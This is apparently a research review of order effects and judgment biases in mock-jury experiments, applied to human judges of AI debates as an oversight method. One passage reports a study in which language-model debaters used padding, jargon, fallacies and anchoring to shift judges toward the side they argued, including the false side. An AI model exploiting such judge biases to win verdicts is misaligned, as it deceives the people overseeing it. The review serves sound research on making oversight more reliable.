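The same model would yield a "correction" of about 12 points even for jurors with no bias to correct, if each juror's midpoint leaning predicted that juror's final answer as strongly as in the real data. Their leanings would differ at the midpoint because they would have read different halves of the evidence, but after they read the rest, their average final probability would be the same in every order. A juror's leaning would still predict the final answer because people differ in lasting ways, such as how far they trust eyewitnesses. So roughly half of the 22.5 points needs no special explanation, and the other half is the recency effect itself.

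The 24-point link between leaning and final answer is only a correlation, because the experimenters randomly assigned jurors to an order and to the leaning question, but nobody can assign a leaning directly. A juror who finds the technician's identification of Hans convincing will lean towards guilty at the midpoint and will still find it convincing at the end, whether or not the leaning had any effect.

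Correction would explain the result only if jurors noticed that their first view was one-sided, compensated for it, and overshot. The study did not measure whether they noticed. Memory is a simpler explanation. Jurors read each item once and decided straight after the last one, so the later items were probably easier to recall. The contrast effect from the belief-adjustment model could also explain the result. Letting half the jurors reread the file before deciding would help to separate these explanations, because rereading should shrink a memory effect but might not shrink a contrast effect.

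A judge of AI arguments usually has the whole transcript and can scroll up. If the recency effect came from forgetting, it may largely disappear when judges can reread, and the theft case would then overstate the advantage of speaking last.

### Evidence that bends towards the verdict

The size of the jurors' coherence shifts did not depend on the order of the evidence or on whether they had stated a leaning. This is compatible with recency, because the researchers measured the shift towards the final verdict and not towards the first leaning. A coherence shift could therefore appear both in a juror who suspected Hans throughout and in one who first suspected him, changed sides when the alibi came up, and then marked down the eyewitness.

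In the journal version, Engel and colleagues add that the shifts did not explain the effect of order on judgments, although similar shifts had explained order effects in research on consumer choices. They suggest that coherence theories of legal judgment may need to give more weight to recency. Alternatively, measuring before and after a whole case may be too coarse to detect how a leaning affects the evaluation of the next item.

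### Measuring distortion one item at a time

Kurt Carlson and Edward Russo's 2001 experiments had that finer resolution. In the first, 126 students judged a civil case and 122 judged a criminal one. In the second, 148 people from the jury pool at a Wisconsin courthouse did the same task. Everyone first watched the 20-minute video that Wisconsin shows to prospective jurors, which warns against hasty conclusions. They then read the background and opening arguments, worked through witness affidavits, and gave a verdict without looking back at the earlier material.

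Marshall (2015), in *Predecisional Information Distortion of Trial Evidence*, explains how to measure information distortion, using a method psychologists first developed for choices between products. Jurors rate each item of evidence and report their leaning as they go. Distortion is the difference between a juror's rating and the average rating from a control group with no case to decide. The difference counts as positive if it favours the side the juror already leaned towards.

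Suppose the scale runs from 1 (favours not guilty) to 9 (favours guilty), and the control group gives an affidavit an average rating of 5.0. A juror's rating of 5.8 is then a distortion of +0.8 if the juror was leaning towards guilty, or −0.8 if the juror was leaning towards not guilty. In Marshall's version, each control participant saw every item attached to a different crime and a different suspect, which kept the control group from forming leanings too.

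According to the American Psychological Association, 75% of the students and 85% of the prospective jurors showed some distortion towards the leading verdict. These percentages are less dramatic than they sound, since about half of all jurors would show such distortion if their ratings varied at random. The size of the distortion is more informative. It grew with the juror's confidence in the leading verdict and was about twice as large among prospective jurors as among students, so a study that tests only students may underestimate the bias. Carlson and Russo suspected that the prospective jurors, who were older, came to the case with firmer beliefs.

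The headline of Scientific American's *Tentative Verdicts Distort Jurors' Final Decisions* overstates these results, since a distorted rating need not change a verdict. Carlson and Russo recommended that jurors delay any overall judgment for as long as possible. This advice is plausible, but their experiments could not test it because all the jurors stated a leaning after every item.

A second gap is that Carlson and Russo recorded which verdict jurors were leaning towards but did not control it. A juror who generally believes the police will lean towards guilty and will also rate the next police affidavit as incriminating, even if the leaning has no influence on the rating. To rule this out, an experimenter has to create the early leaning.

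Marshall did so with a case about embezzlement. Of the six items of evidence, one strongly favoured guilt, one strongly favoured innocence, and four were roughly neutral. The two strong items came first and last, and Marshall randomised their order for each participant. Among the 265 people analysed, those who read the strong prosecution item first rated the later evidence as more incriminating, on average, than those who read the strong defence item first.

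The difference appeared at the second, fourth and sixth positions but not at the third and fifth. This pattern probably reflects the items more than the jurors. One order was the reverse of the other, so the item in second place for one group was in fifth place for the other. If an item looked more incriminating in this case than in the control group's unrelated cases, it would enlarge the gap at one position and shrink it at the other. Averaging over the four neutral positions cancels this effect, but it doesn't cancel for the last item, where Marshall found the most distortion. Each group rated its final strong item as less extreme than the control group had, and people might do that with any strong item once they have other evidence to compare it with.

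The order of the evidence had no detectable effect on verdicts, although people who rated the evidence as more incriminating were more likely to convict. About 74% of participants acquitted, and a general reluctance to convict may have hidden a small effect of order.

In consumer research, a leaning created in the same way did change the outcome. Bond and colleagues describe an experiment by Carlson, Meloy and Russo (2006) in which people read the same facts in different orders and then chose between two brands. About 70% chose the brand the first facts favoured, and the researchers attributed this to distorted ratings of the later facts. Marshall reports that one of the choices was between two similarly attractive backpacks, with one favourable fact about each and otherwise neutral information.

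The backpack results may be a better guide to AI debate than the mock-jury results. A debate judge picks one of two answers and has no presumption of innocence to fall back on, so when the arguments look evenly matched, a small distortion can decide the outcome. But real debates contain far more than two informative statements and, unlike in the backpack research, an opponent can point out that the judge has misread one.

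*It Must Have Been Him* (Carbone, 2015) randomised both the order of the items and which side each one favoured, so no particular sequence could produce the result. Among 306 mock jurors, leanings partway through still predicted how people rated later ambiguous evidence. The jurors' attitudes to prosecution and defence before the case predicted the direction and size of the shifts, and lasting differences of this kind can make a leaning look more influential than it is. The jurors were unaware of how far their ratings had moved.

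Carbone tested two obvious remedies, asking some jurors to justify their decisions and others to play devil's advocate on each item, but neither reduced the shifts. High confidence doesn't show that a verdict is reliable either. In earlier work by Holyoak and Simon that Carbone reviews, roughly half the participants convicted and half acquitted in the same ambiguous case, and nearly all of them gave the highest or next-to-highest confidence rating.

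Carbone found no coherence shifts in a separate study of public defenders. This suggests that experienced readers may behave differently, which matters here because the people who check long proofs are usually experts. But public defenders spend their careers arguing for the defense, so their results may reflect that habit more than expertise in weighing evidence.

### Why the older courtroom studies disagree

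In a 1968 review, the legal scholar Robert Lawson predicted with reasonable confidence that primacy influences jurors. The review, as recounted in Temple Law School's *Brain Lessons*, also mentions some success in reducing the effect by warning people about first impressions. Walker, Thibaut and Andreoli (1972) varied which side went first and whether each side ordered its arguments from weak to strong or from strong to weak. They found the opposite effect, recency, in three of the four combinations.

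Experiments continued to disagree. Stone (1969) and Donald Pennington's *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982) found primacy. (The story model is the work of a different Pennington, Nancy.) Furnham (1986), Costabile and Klein (2005), and most later studies found recency. The experiments differ in so many ways that nobody can say for certain which difference matters, but a few are good candidates.

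Stone's experiment may have found primacy, where Engel and colleagues found recency, partly because of what jurors read last. As Engel and colleagues describe it, Stone's jurors read one side's case, marked a tentative verdict, read the other side's case and marked another. Then they all got the same forceful closing speech from the prosecution, so neither side's evidence was the last thing they read. That would weaken any recency effect and make primacy easier to see. Stone's jurors had also committed themselves on paper after reading only one side, but Engel and colleagues asked for a leaning at a similar point and still found recency, so the commitment alone probably doesn't explain Stone's result.

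Differences in realism may also explain why some experiments find primacy and others recency. Pennington argued that earlier experiments, including those behind Thibaut and Walker's claim of pervasive recency, did not simulate courtroom procedure properly. He kept the structure of a criminal trial and rearranged the witnesses and their testimony within it. Guilty verdicts were more common when the strongest witness statements came first. A trial with its procedure intact gives jurors a framework before the evidence starts, and a strong early witness can fill it in, while reading items one by one from a screen gives them much less of a framework.

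Opening statements may work similarly. In a study by Wells, Wrightsman and Miene (1985), the defence won more acquittals when it made its opening statement early, ideally before the prosecution's. Kassin, Reddy and Tulloch (1990) placed a lawyer's explanation either before or after an ambiguous piece of evidence. People who enjoy effortful thinking were influenced more when the explanation came before the evidence, and other people when it came after. If this holds for AI debates, a persuasive framing at the start could influence careful judges most.

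Some apparent order effects are caused by content. Insko (1962) compared statements that gave only one side's case with statements that also discussed and dismissed the opposing evidence. He found recency when a one-sided statement came before a two-sided one, and primacy when the two-sided statement came first and jurors knew from the start that the facts were in dispute. In both cases the advantage went to the speaker who addressed the other side's evidence. A debater may gain more from answering the strongest objection than from any place in the speaking order.

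In *The effect of evidence order on jurors’ verdicts*, jurors read about a homicide case with two strong and two weak pieces of evidence. They convicted more often when a strong piece came last, as would be expected if jurors average the evidence instead of adding it up.

By contrast, *Combined Anchoring* found no order effect among 475 German law students who saw both the prosecution's and the defence's demands, although both demands influenced their decisions. A demand is short and clear, so people have little to forget or reinterpret. This fits the idea that order effects need material that strains memory or allows more than one reading.

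For long arguments, the most important difference is how soon people decide after seeing the evidence. Spottswood (2015), in *Ordering Proof*, expects recency when people face a lot of difficult evidence and must decide immediately. He expects primacy in most American trials, where lawyers work to make their evidence memorable and the decision comes after a pause for instructions. The recency effect that Costabile and Klein found depended partly on how well jurors remembered the evidence, and a delay would weaken the advantage of the latest evidence.

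*Timing and Type of Pretrial Publicity Affect Mock-Jurors' Decisions and Predecisional Distortion* (2012) fits this account. Participants read eight news stories about a defendant over 10 to 12 days and then watched the murder trial. Among those who read a mixture of positive and negative stories, the side they favoured while reading followed the most recent stories, but distortion and final verdicts showed primacy. The trial came between the stories and the verdict, so the last story was no longer fresh when people decided.

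Engel and colleagues' jurors finished the session in about 45 minutes. Someone who judges a short debate in one sitting is in much the same position, except that they can reread. A mathematician who works through a long proof over a week, and decides some days after forming a first impression, is more like the people who read the news stories. For the mathematician, the mock-jury evidence gives more reason to worry about the opening pages than about the last ones.

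## What an interim judgment does to the final one

Carlson and Russo advised jurors to put off any overall judgment, but testing that advice requires a comparison with people who state fewer opinions along the way, or none. Older research hints that asking for these opinions affects the final judgment. White, Pothos and Busemeyer (2014), in *Sometimes it does hurt to ask*, quote a tally from Hogarth and Einhorn's 1992 review. All 16 studies with step-by-step responses found recency, while 19 of the 27 with only an end-of-sequence response found primacy. The two groups of studies differed in other ways too, so the tally can't show that asking caused the difference.

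### The same case, answered in two ways

In 1998, Kerstholt and Jackson published an early study of evidence order and the availability of background information in judicial decisions. Qiao and Lagnado cite it for the idea that people who answer step by step keep adjusting a running belief. In their own first study, they gave 159 people online a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, an English mother whose murder convictions the Court of Appeal overturned in 2003. The case had four items of evidence for the prosecution and four for the defence. One group gave a probability of guilt and a verdict after every item, and the other only after each set of four.

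People who answered after every item gave a final probability of guilt that averaged 67% if they had read the defence evidence first and 48% if they had read the prosecution evidence first, a recency effect of 19 points. Their verdicts differed in the same direction. Among people who judged whole sets, order had no significant effect on either measure, but they also gave an opinion between the two sets. The study therefore compares seven interim judgments with one, and it lacks a group that made no interim judgment.

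The analysis of the second study included 93 people, who all judged the first set item by item and the second set as a whole. The final averages were 60.7% with the defence first and 55.4% with the prosecution first, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.28). Qiao and Lagnado conclude that recency appears only when people judge the *last* set item by item.

This is plausible, but the study was small, and its figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 4 points of primacy to 15 points of recency. A 19-point effect is therefore unlikely, but an effect as large as the one Engel and colleagues found is still possible. Qiao and Lagnado also didn't test the reverse arrangement, in which people judge the first set as a whole and the second item by item. If they are right, the recency effect should return in that arrangement.

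### No order effect, but not even-handed either

Qiao and Lagnado also compared each stated probability with the Bayesian probability calculated from that person's own ratings of how likely the evidence was under guilt and under innocence. The two often differed for people who had just judged a whole set.

| Last set judged whole | Stated probability of guilt | Calculated from their own ratings |
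|---|---|---|
| Study 1, prosecution first | 50% | 63% |
| Study 2, prosecution first | 55% | 70% |
| Study 2, defence first | 61% | 49% |

(The difference in the last row is not statistically significant, at p = 0.067. In Study 1, people who read the defence evidence first ended close to the calculated value.)

If the people in the second study had followed their own ratings, they would have shown a primacy effect of 21 points, with 70% for one order and 49% for the other. Instead they moved further towards the last set than their ratings justified, which roughly cancelled the primacy effect. So the missing order effect doesn't show that they weighed the evidence evenly.

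The ratings probably implied primacy because it is hard to rate four items with one pair of percentages. Suppose each item is twice as likely if the defendant is guilty. If the items are independent, the four together are 16 times as likely, which a juror could express as 80% if guilty and 5% if innocent. A juror who answers 80% and 40%, as for a single item, gives the whole set the weight of one item. The first set got its full weight because people rated its four items separately. Qiao and Lagnado also suspect that the question about whole sets was too difficult.

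The people who answered after every item showed a large order effect, yet their stated and calculated probabilities did not differ significantly at any single stage. Order makes no difference under Bayes' rule, so if these people had started from similar beliefs and updated exactly by their own ratings, the 19-point gap could only have arisen because they rated the same items differently in the two orders. Small errors in updating could also have built up over the sequence, since the stated and calculated values did differ when all the stages were analysed together (p = 0.004). Qiao and Lagnado don't report a comparison of each item's ratings between the two orders, which would help to decide between these explanations.

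### Repeated answers while the evidence points one way

Frequent questioning had the reverse effect in Yearsley and Pothos (2016), *Zeno's paradox in decision making*, making people slower to change their minds. Participants read that a man named Smith was accused of murdering his flatmate with sleeping pills. Before seeing any further evidence, 95% in the first experiment and 89% in the second thought Smith innocent. The analysis covers only these people, 425 in the first experiment and 516 in the second.

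They then read 12 weak items of evidence, all against Smith, such as a previous conviction for assault. One group chose "guilty" or "innocent" again only after the twelfth item. Five other groups chose more often, after every one, two, three, four or six items.

The researchers derived their prediction from quantum probability, which uses the mathematics of quantum physics to model judgments but doesn't assume that the brain is a quantum device. The model represents a belief as an arrow that can point to "innocent", to "guilty" at a right angle to that, or somewhere in between. Each item of evidence against Smith turns the arrow slightly towards "guilty", and the probability of answering "innocent" is the squared cosine of the angle between the arrow and "innocent". Giving an answer moves the arrow to that answer, so when someone says "innocent", the angle returns to zero and later evidence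 turns the arrow from there.

A small turn hardly affects the answer. After a turn of 45 degrees, the chance of answering "guilty" is 50%, but after a twelfth of that turn it is only 0.4%. If the person answers after every item, the arrow keeps snapping back before the turns can add up. In the simplest version of the model, the probability of saying "innocent" at every one of N equally spaced answers is

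[cos(γ/N)]^(2N),

where γ is the total angle that the evidence would turn the arrow if nobody asked anything until the end. Physicists call the equivalent behaviour of an unstable particle the quantum Zeno effect, and often explain it with the saying that a watched pot never boils.

Real people sometimes give an answer that doesn't match their belief, and more questions give them more chances to do so. Yearsley and Pothos estimated this error rate at 3% in their first experiment. The table combines that rate with a made-up total turn of 45 degrees and 12 equally strong items. The last column is for people whose earlier answers don't influence their beliefs.

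| Answers after reading evidence | Quantum model, no errors | Quantum model, 3% errors | Answers have no influence, 3% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 49% | 49% |
| 2 | 73% | 67% | 46% |
| 3 | 81% | 72% | 44% |
| 6 | 90% | 73% | 40% |
| 12 | 95% | 64% | 34% |

*Chance of answering "innocent" every time*

In the first experiment, the share of people who said "innocent" every time generally rose with the number of interim judgments, then dipped when there were very many (third column). In a companion paper, *Intermediate Judgments Inhibit Belief Updating*, Yearsley and Pothos (2016) calculate that these results were about 340,000 times as probable under the quantum model as under a matched model in which answers have no influence.

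In the second experiment, people who gave one interim judgment, halfway through, were less likely to stick with "innocent" than people who gave none. The share who stuck with it rose only with more frequent questions. Yearsley and Pothos suggest that people attend less to each successive item, and that stopping to answer restores their attention. On this account, after one interim judgment, the renewed attention to the later evidence outweighed the influence of the earlier answer.

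### Quantum probability or ordinary commitment?

The figure of 340,000 shows that earlier answers matter. It's much weaker support for the quantum explanation, because the rival model allowed earlier answers no influence at all. A more ordinary explanation is that people like to be consistent. The procedure encouraged this, since participants had to write a justification for every answer and then saw a screen reminding them what they had said.

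Yearsley and Pothos argue that a memory-based model of this kind would need two special features to reproduce the quantum predictions. The memory of an earlier answer would have to override all the evidence that came before that answer, rather than count as one more piece of evidence. Beliefs would also have to be "sticky", so that evidence moves people less when they are nearly certain. That is a fair point about matching the quantum model exactly, but a commitment explanation only has to fit the data, which are noisy enough to allow a less exact match.

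A third reason may be that people who stop after each item never add the items up. None of the 12 items was enough to convict Smith on its own, so they may ask "does this prove it?" each time and correctly answer no. An experiment could separate this from commitment by letting some participants answer privately, with no justification and no reminder. Commitment should weaken under those conditions, but participants should still fail to add up the items.

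### A rating that sharpens the contrast

In the third kind of experiment, the material changes direction after the interim judgment. White and colleagues showed students pairs of adverts, one with a pleasant picture and one with an unpleasant picture, and asked how the second advert made them feel, from 1 (very unhappy) to 9 (very happy). On some trials the students rated the first advert too, and on others they only looked at it.

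*The cost of asking* (White, Pothos and Jarrett, 2020) reports that after rating one thing, people give a more contrasting rating to an opposite thing that follows. The paper calls this the evaluation bias. In one experiment, with 20 students, an unpleasant advert averaged 3.81 when the students had first rated a pleasant one and 4.36 when they had only looked at the pleasant one. In the reverse order, the pleasant advert averaged 6.63 when they had rated the unpleasant one and 5.60 when they had not. Two other experiments, with 54 and 41 students, found the same pattern.

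To test whether simply seeing a number was enough, White, Pothos and Busemeyer showed 21 of the students a made-up rating of the first advert, supposedly from another participant. They found no correlation between that number and the student's rating of the second advert, but with so few students they could have missed a modest effect.

In *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025) ran the test with criminal cases on 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people with no legal background, all in Poland. Everyone read summaries of six real cases, each with an incriminating part and an exonerating part, and rated guilt from 1 to 10. For half of the cases, they also rated guilt after the first part. In *Legal Decision Biases in GPT*, Bessis, Wills and colleagues (2026) gave the same task to GPT models and reported the human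 averages.

| Final rating of guilt | Incriminating part first | Exonerating part first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interim rating | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| Interim rating after the first part | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

The interim rating roughly doubled the recency effect. People who gave only a final rating also showed the effect, so leaving out the interim rating would have reduced it but not removed it.

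Legal experience did not clearly protect people from order effects. On a scale from 0 to 1, order shifted the final ratings by 0.21 among lay people, 0.14 among judges, 0.12 among prosecutors and 0.08 among attorneys. These differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.073), and the professional groups were too small to show whether training helps somewhat.

Participants read the cases in printed booklets, wherever and whenever they liked, and the recency effect appeared even though they could have turned back a page. This is weak evidence that the effect doesn't come only from forgetting, because Wojciechowski and colleagues had told participants to read the parts in sequence and could not see whether anyone looked back. They repeated the study with 52 psychology students in a classroom and found both effects again. When students returned three weeks later and read the same cases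 with different names, the order effect remained but the interim rating no longer made a difference. Many students said they recognised the cases, so the later result may be a poor guide to what happens on a first reading.

The effect of order also depended heavily on the case. It was largest when a suspect confessed to possessing amphetamine but a laboratory found that the powder was salt and caffeine. It was smallest when the two parts of the case differed only on whether the suspect had an accomplice. The amphetamine case is more worrying for AI arguments because the laboratory result should settle the charge wherever it appears, much as a valid counterexample should settle a dispute about a proof.

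### Why asking slows some people and swings others

Two of these results seem to conflict. Smith's judges stuck to their opinion when researchers kept asking for it, while Qiao and Lagnado's participants, who answered after every item, shifted towards whichever item came last. The experiments differ in at least three ways that could matter.

| Study | Interim judgments | Direction of the evidence | Form of the answer | Result |
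|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qiao and Lagnado, item by item | 7 | Reverses halfway | Probability and verdict | Recency |
| Qiao and Lagnado, whole sets | 1 | Reverses halfway | Probability and verdict | No significant order effect |
| Engel and colleagues | 0 or 1 | Reverses in the two extreme orders | Non-binding leaning | No significant effect of asking |
| Wojciechowski and colleagues | 0 or 1 | Reverses halfway | Rating from 1 to 10 | Asking roughly doubled recency |
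| Yearsley and Pothos | 0 to 11 | All against Smith | "Guilty" or "innocent" | Frequent asking slowed change |

The number of interim judgments can't be the whole explanation, since more of them went with larger swings in one experiment and smaller swings in another. Whether the evidence reverses direction explains more. When it does, an interim judgment comes just after a block of material that all favours one side, and the next block contradicts the view the judge has just stated. Smith's judges faced no such reversal, and their doubts built up slowly against an answer they had already given.

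Both results could arise because giving an answer replaces a mixed impression with a simple label. Someone who has begun to doubt Smith but still says "innocent" may lose track of those doubts. Someone who has read only incriminating evidence and rates guilt at 8 has few doubts to lose track of, and the exonerating evidence would then stand out against a clear statement of guilt. None of these experiments tested this idea directly.

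The quantum models describe both effects with the same snap of the arrow, but they need different assumptions about where the arrow was beforehand. Answering "innocent" in Smith's case moves the arrow away from "guilty", whereas rating the first advert in the advert experiments moves it closer to the opposite feeling. An experimenter therefore can't tell from the snap alone whether an interim judgment will slow the next change of mind or exaggerate it.

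The form of the answer may matter just as much. A judge who gives probabilities can record a small doubt by moving from 20% to 25%, but a judge who must say "guilty" or "innocent" gives the same answer at both, and each repetition adds another answer to stay consistent with. If this is right, regularly asking judges which side is winning would make them stubborn, while regularly asking them for a probability would carry a greater risk of recency effects.

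The form of the question might also help explain why Engel and colleagues found no clear effect of asking for an interim judgment. Their question was non-binding, while Wojciechowski and colleagues asked for a number on the same scale as the final rating. But the two results may be compatible. Asking increased recency by about 10% of the scale in Wojciechowski and colleagues' study, which is at the edge of Engel and colleagues' confidence interval.

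No experiment here had the structure of a debate. Michael and colleagues' judges usually heard from both sides before giving each new probability, whereas the mock jurors in most of these experiments gave theirs after hearing a block from one side. Balanced rounds probably would not produce swings as large, but the last speaker before each answer might still have some advantage.

A long proof resembles Smith's case more closely. Suppose a reader pauses after every page of a ten-page proof to ask whether it still looks right, and each page contains one step that seems slightly doubtful. No single doubt is enough to reject the proof, so the reader says yes each time, and may reach the end without noticing that the ten doubts together make the proof unlikely to be sound. The Smith experiments suggest that this could happen, but they used only 12 short items and took about ten minutes.

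### Interim judgments and step judgments

In all the legal experiments, the interim judgments were opinions on the whole question of guilt. None had a group that rated only single items and gave no view on guilt until the end. The results are therefore a reason to be careful about asking judges of AI arguments who is winning, but they don't show that asking whether line 12 follows from line 11 would have the same effect.

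Two of the studies come close to collecting step judgments. Qiao and Lagnado asked about the likelihood of single items, but always together with a probability of guilt and a verdict, so nobody can separate the effects of the two kinds of question. They suggest that the likelihood questions may have helped people update more sensibly. In two of the advert experiments by White and colleagues, each rating concerned a separate advert, and rating one still changed the rating of the next, so judging items one at a time can produce contrast effects of its own. Contrast may have less effect on judgments of a proof, because there is usually a right answer about whether an inference is valid, but none about how a picture makes someone feel.

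A leaning can also bias a judge's assessment of a step even if nobody asked the judge to state it. In three experiments, Bond and colleagues found that people who had formed a good or bad first impression of an option rated its later attributes in line with that impression.

Experimenters should therefore measure separately whether a leaning distorts the step judgments and whether making step judgments changes the final verdict. They could give four groups the same argument in two orders. One group would answer only at the end, one would also give interim judgments, one would also give step judgments, and one would give both. The argument should contain some steps that experts have already classified as valid or invalid, so that the experimenters can count errors as well as changes of mind. If step judgments alone reduced the order effect but adding interim judgments brought it back, that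 would be good evidence for not asking for a verdict until the end.

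## Experiments with people judging AI debates

Researchers who study AI debate mostly want to know whether it helps people find the right answer, so their evidence on order effects tends to be a by-product. For example, Liu and colleagues were testing whether manipulative rhetoric can win a debate when they found that the side that spoke first had a large advantage, though it's less clear that speaking first caused it.

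### The side that spoke first

Liu and colleagues had language models write 68 debates about four detective stories with known solutions. One side accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate without seeing the story, and earned an extra $0.50 for choosing the right side. Judging by the minimum reading times, the debates were short, at roughly 610 to 830 words.

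| Judges | Right when the true side spoke first | Right when the true side spoke second |
|---|---|---|
| All 369 | 63% | 41% |
| The 72 whose debate had no manipulated speeches | 75% | 32% |

About 61% of all judges sided with the first speaker, but only about 52% were right, which is barely better than chance. Speaking order therefore predicted the verdicts better than actual guilt did.

If speaking order caused the first speaker's advantage, it is a primacy effect. Engel and colleagues, by contrast, found a recency effect in their theft case, and the belief-adjustment model also predicts recency for a short series of complex items. Forgetting can't easily explain the advantage, since it would normally hurt the earlier speeches more, and judges could reopen earlier turns.

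The format may matter more, because the first speaker introduced the incident and the people involved to a judge who knew nothing about them. The second speaker then went over the same events using different facts. An early opening statement may help the defence in court for the same reason.

### Speaking order or choice of story?

Liu and colleagues kept the speaking order the same in every version of a story. The true side spoke first in two of the stories and second in the other two. The order is balanced across the whole set, as they say, but comparing "true side first" with "true side second" also means comparing different stories.

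They report accuracy for each story among the 242 judges whose written reasons they analysed.

| Story | Side that spoke first | Judges who were right | Judges who sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Our Quarterback Is Missing* | True | 72% | 72% |
| *The Diamond Necklace* | True | 66% | 66% |
| *The Missing Briefcase* | False | 29% | 71% |
| *The Mystery of the Leprechaun's Trophy* | False | 51% | 49% |

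The first speaker won easily in three stories and roughly tied in the fourth. Judges may favour whoever speaks first, or the first speaker may have happened to accuse the more plausible suspect in those three stories. If order had no effect and a coin toss decided which side got the more plausible suspect, the first speaker would still win at least three of four stories 31% of the time.

Liu and colleagues calculated their p-value (below 0.001) as if the 369 judges were independent tests of speaking order. That would be reasonable if they had varied the order within each story. They didn't, so having only four stories severely limits what they can conclude. Treating each story as one observation gives an average of about 65% for the first speaker, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 48% to 81%. An advantage for the first speaker is still more likely than not, but its size is very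 uncertain.

Six AI models also judged the four debates that had no manipulated speeches. They were right in 5 of 12 verdicts when the true side spoke first and 8 of 12 when it spoke second, the reverse of the human pattern. So the two stories in which the true side spoke second weren't harder for every reader, though AI judges may have their own order effects.

A follow-up could run every story in both orders. Even swapping only the two opening speeches, and leaving the four later ones as they are, would help. The opening speeches present facts without arguing for anyone's guilt, so they should make sense in either order. If the verdicts changed, the likely cause would be which description of the scene came first.

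### What rhetoric did to the first speaker's lead

Liu and colleagues tested four manipulative styles: padding, jargon, fallacies and "anchoring", in which a debater keeps tying its later arguments to facts from the opening. In 64 of the 68 debates, one side used one of these styles in its later speeches. On average, the styles moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (p = 0.002). Anchoring moved verdicts 9.2 points, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.4 to 20.4, so chance could explain the shift.

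The anchoring result is only indirect evidence about early leanings. The opening speeches were identical in every version of a story, so judges in the anchoring condition had no more reason than other judges to lean one way after reading them. The anchoring version differed in how often a debater reminded judges of the opening. The figures for all four styles may also be too high for ordinary debates, because Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if it had shifted at least one of the six AI models in the intended direction and none in the opposite direction.

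The 8.6 points are an average over both speaking positions, and the raw figures look lopsided.

| Whose speeches were manipulative | Judges who sided with the first speaker |
|---|---|
| Neither side's | 71% |
| First speaker's | 67% |
| Second speaker's | 50% |

Rhetoric doesn't seem to have helped the first speaker, but the second speaker used it to eliminate the first speaker's lead. The 71% comes from only 72 people, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower. If the pattern is real, though, a good enough second speaker can overcome the advantage of going first.

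Since Liu and colleagues asked for a verdict only after the last turn, nobody knows when the judges started to favour the first speaker or whether this changed how they read the rest of the debate. In the necklace story, for example, the real thief's pointed heels could have left marks in the carpet, while the innocent suspect, a colonel, wore a baggy suit with pockets large enough to hide a necklace. Of the 34 judges who based their verdict on physical evidence, 29 were right, compared with only 4 of the 16 who gave other reasons, often that the colonel had the opportunity.

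A judge may have dismissed the marks because they already suspected the colonel, or come to suspect the colonel because they thought little of the marks from the start. Judges wrote their reasons after the verdict, so we can't tell from those reasons which came first. Item-by-item ratings, like those in the mock-jury studies of distortion, would be more informative.

### Beliefs recorded round by round

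Michael and colleagues recorded judges' beliefs as the debate went on. Their 2023 experiment is old for this field, and GPT-4 was a poor debater, so the most useful sessions are the 154 debates between people. In 91% of these, the judge started with no real opinion, at between 45% and 55%. Debates lasted 2.7 rounds on average. Across the whole experiment, sessions averaged about 1,000 words.

Judges were overconfident when they gave a probability of 95% or more, since they were right 88% of the time, but they tended to be underconfident below 90%. This is mildly reassuring about early leanings because it doesn't suggest that judges generally rush to a strong view. However, the researchers pooled probabilities from all rounds, so the result can't show what happened to judges who leaned the wrong way early on.

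The published analysis does not relate judges' early changes in belief to their final errors. Michael and colleagues have released a dataset of the debates. If it includes the probabilities from every round, a researcher could take all the cases in which a judge gave an answer a probability of 70% after the opening statements and calculate the average probability for that answer at the end.

If judges update correctly, later arguments will make some more confident and others less, but their average should stay at 70%. An average of 80% could mean that judges drift towards their early leaning, or that they were too cautious at first and then learned something, so the researcher must check how often the answer was right. The increase was justified if the answer was right 80% of the time, but if it was right only 70% of the time, the judges became overconfident. If the average fell to 60% while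 the answer was right 70% of the time, that would suggest the judges gave later arguments too much weight.

Michael and colleagues did analyse the wrong verdicts, apparently 24 of them (the number that fits their percentages). In 38% of these, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater. An early leaning could cause that, but so could tiredness or haste. Knowing the judge's probability just before the missed argument would make this category more informative. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to present important evidence, which no judge could have made up for.

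Judges could end the debate, so a leaning could also have affected the verdict by leading them to stop early. Judges had stopped too early in a third of the wrong verdicts, but the researchers don't report how many correct verdicts came after one round, so we can't tell whether stopping early causes errors.

The scoring rule gave judges a reason to continue. A well-calibrated judge who was 90% confident would gain from another round if it was likely to raise that confidence to 92%. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges stopped anyway because another round took time and effort. A confident early leaning makes stopping more tempting, so in this protocol it can decide the verdict even if it doesn't distort how the judge reads the arguments.

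Khan and colleagues also tested human judges on debates of up to 900 words about stories the judges hadn't read. The judges were right 88% of the time after a debate and 76% after a consultancy. These results provide little evidence about order effects, because the position bias that Khan and colleagues describe was in AI judges. The results do support the point about weak debaters, since the researchers traced about two thirds of the wrong verdicts after debates to the honest side's poor choice of quotations.

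### Opinions formed before the debate

Judges may also have an opinion before the debate starts. Carro and colleagues asked people about ten technologies that most know little about. Each person first said which of two general statements was true (for example, that humans have or have not built supersonic aircraft that can fly reliably). They then chose between two more specific claims consistent with those statements, read a debate about the claims, and chose again.

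In the experiment that tested this procedure on its own, accuracy among 92 judges rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Among 80 judges who went through a consultancy instead, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The comparison slightly favors debate, because the debate group happened to start well below 50% and had more room to improve.

Two of the other experiments, on group deliberation, began in the same way, with people judging a debate alone before they discussed it. Adding up the counts for all three gives 324 people, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. The gain is smaller than in the headline but much less likely to be a fluke. (The 507 people in the study as a whole also include the consultancy group and a group that answered a different question after the debate.)

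The same counts show who changed their minds.

| First answer | Changed it after a debate | Changed it after a consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16% (25 of 157) | 44% (18 of 41) |
| Wrong | 35% (58 of 167) | 41% (16 of 39) |

Judges in the consultancies changed their answers about equally often whether they had been right or wrong. In the debates, judges were about twice as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one, but about two thirds of those who started out wrong were still wrong after reading both sides.

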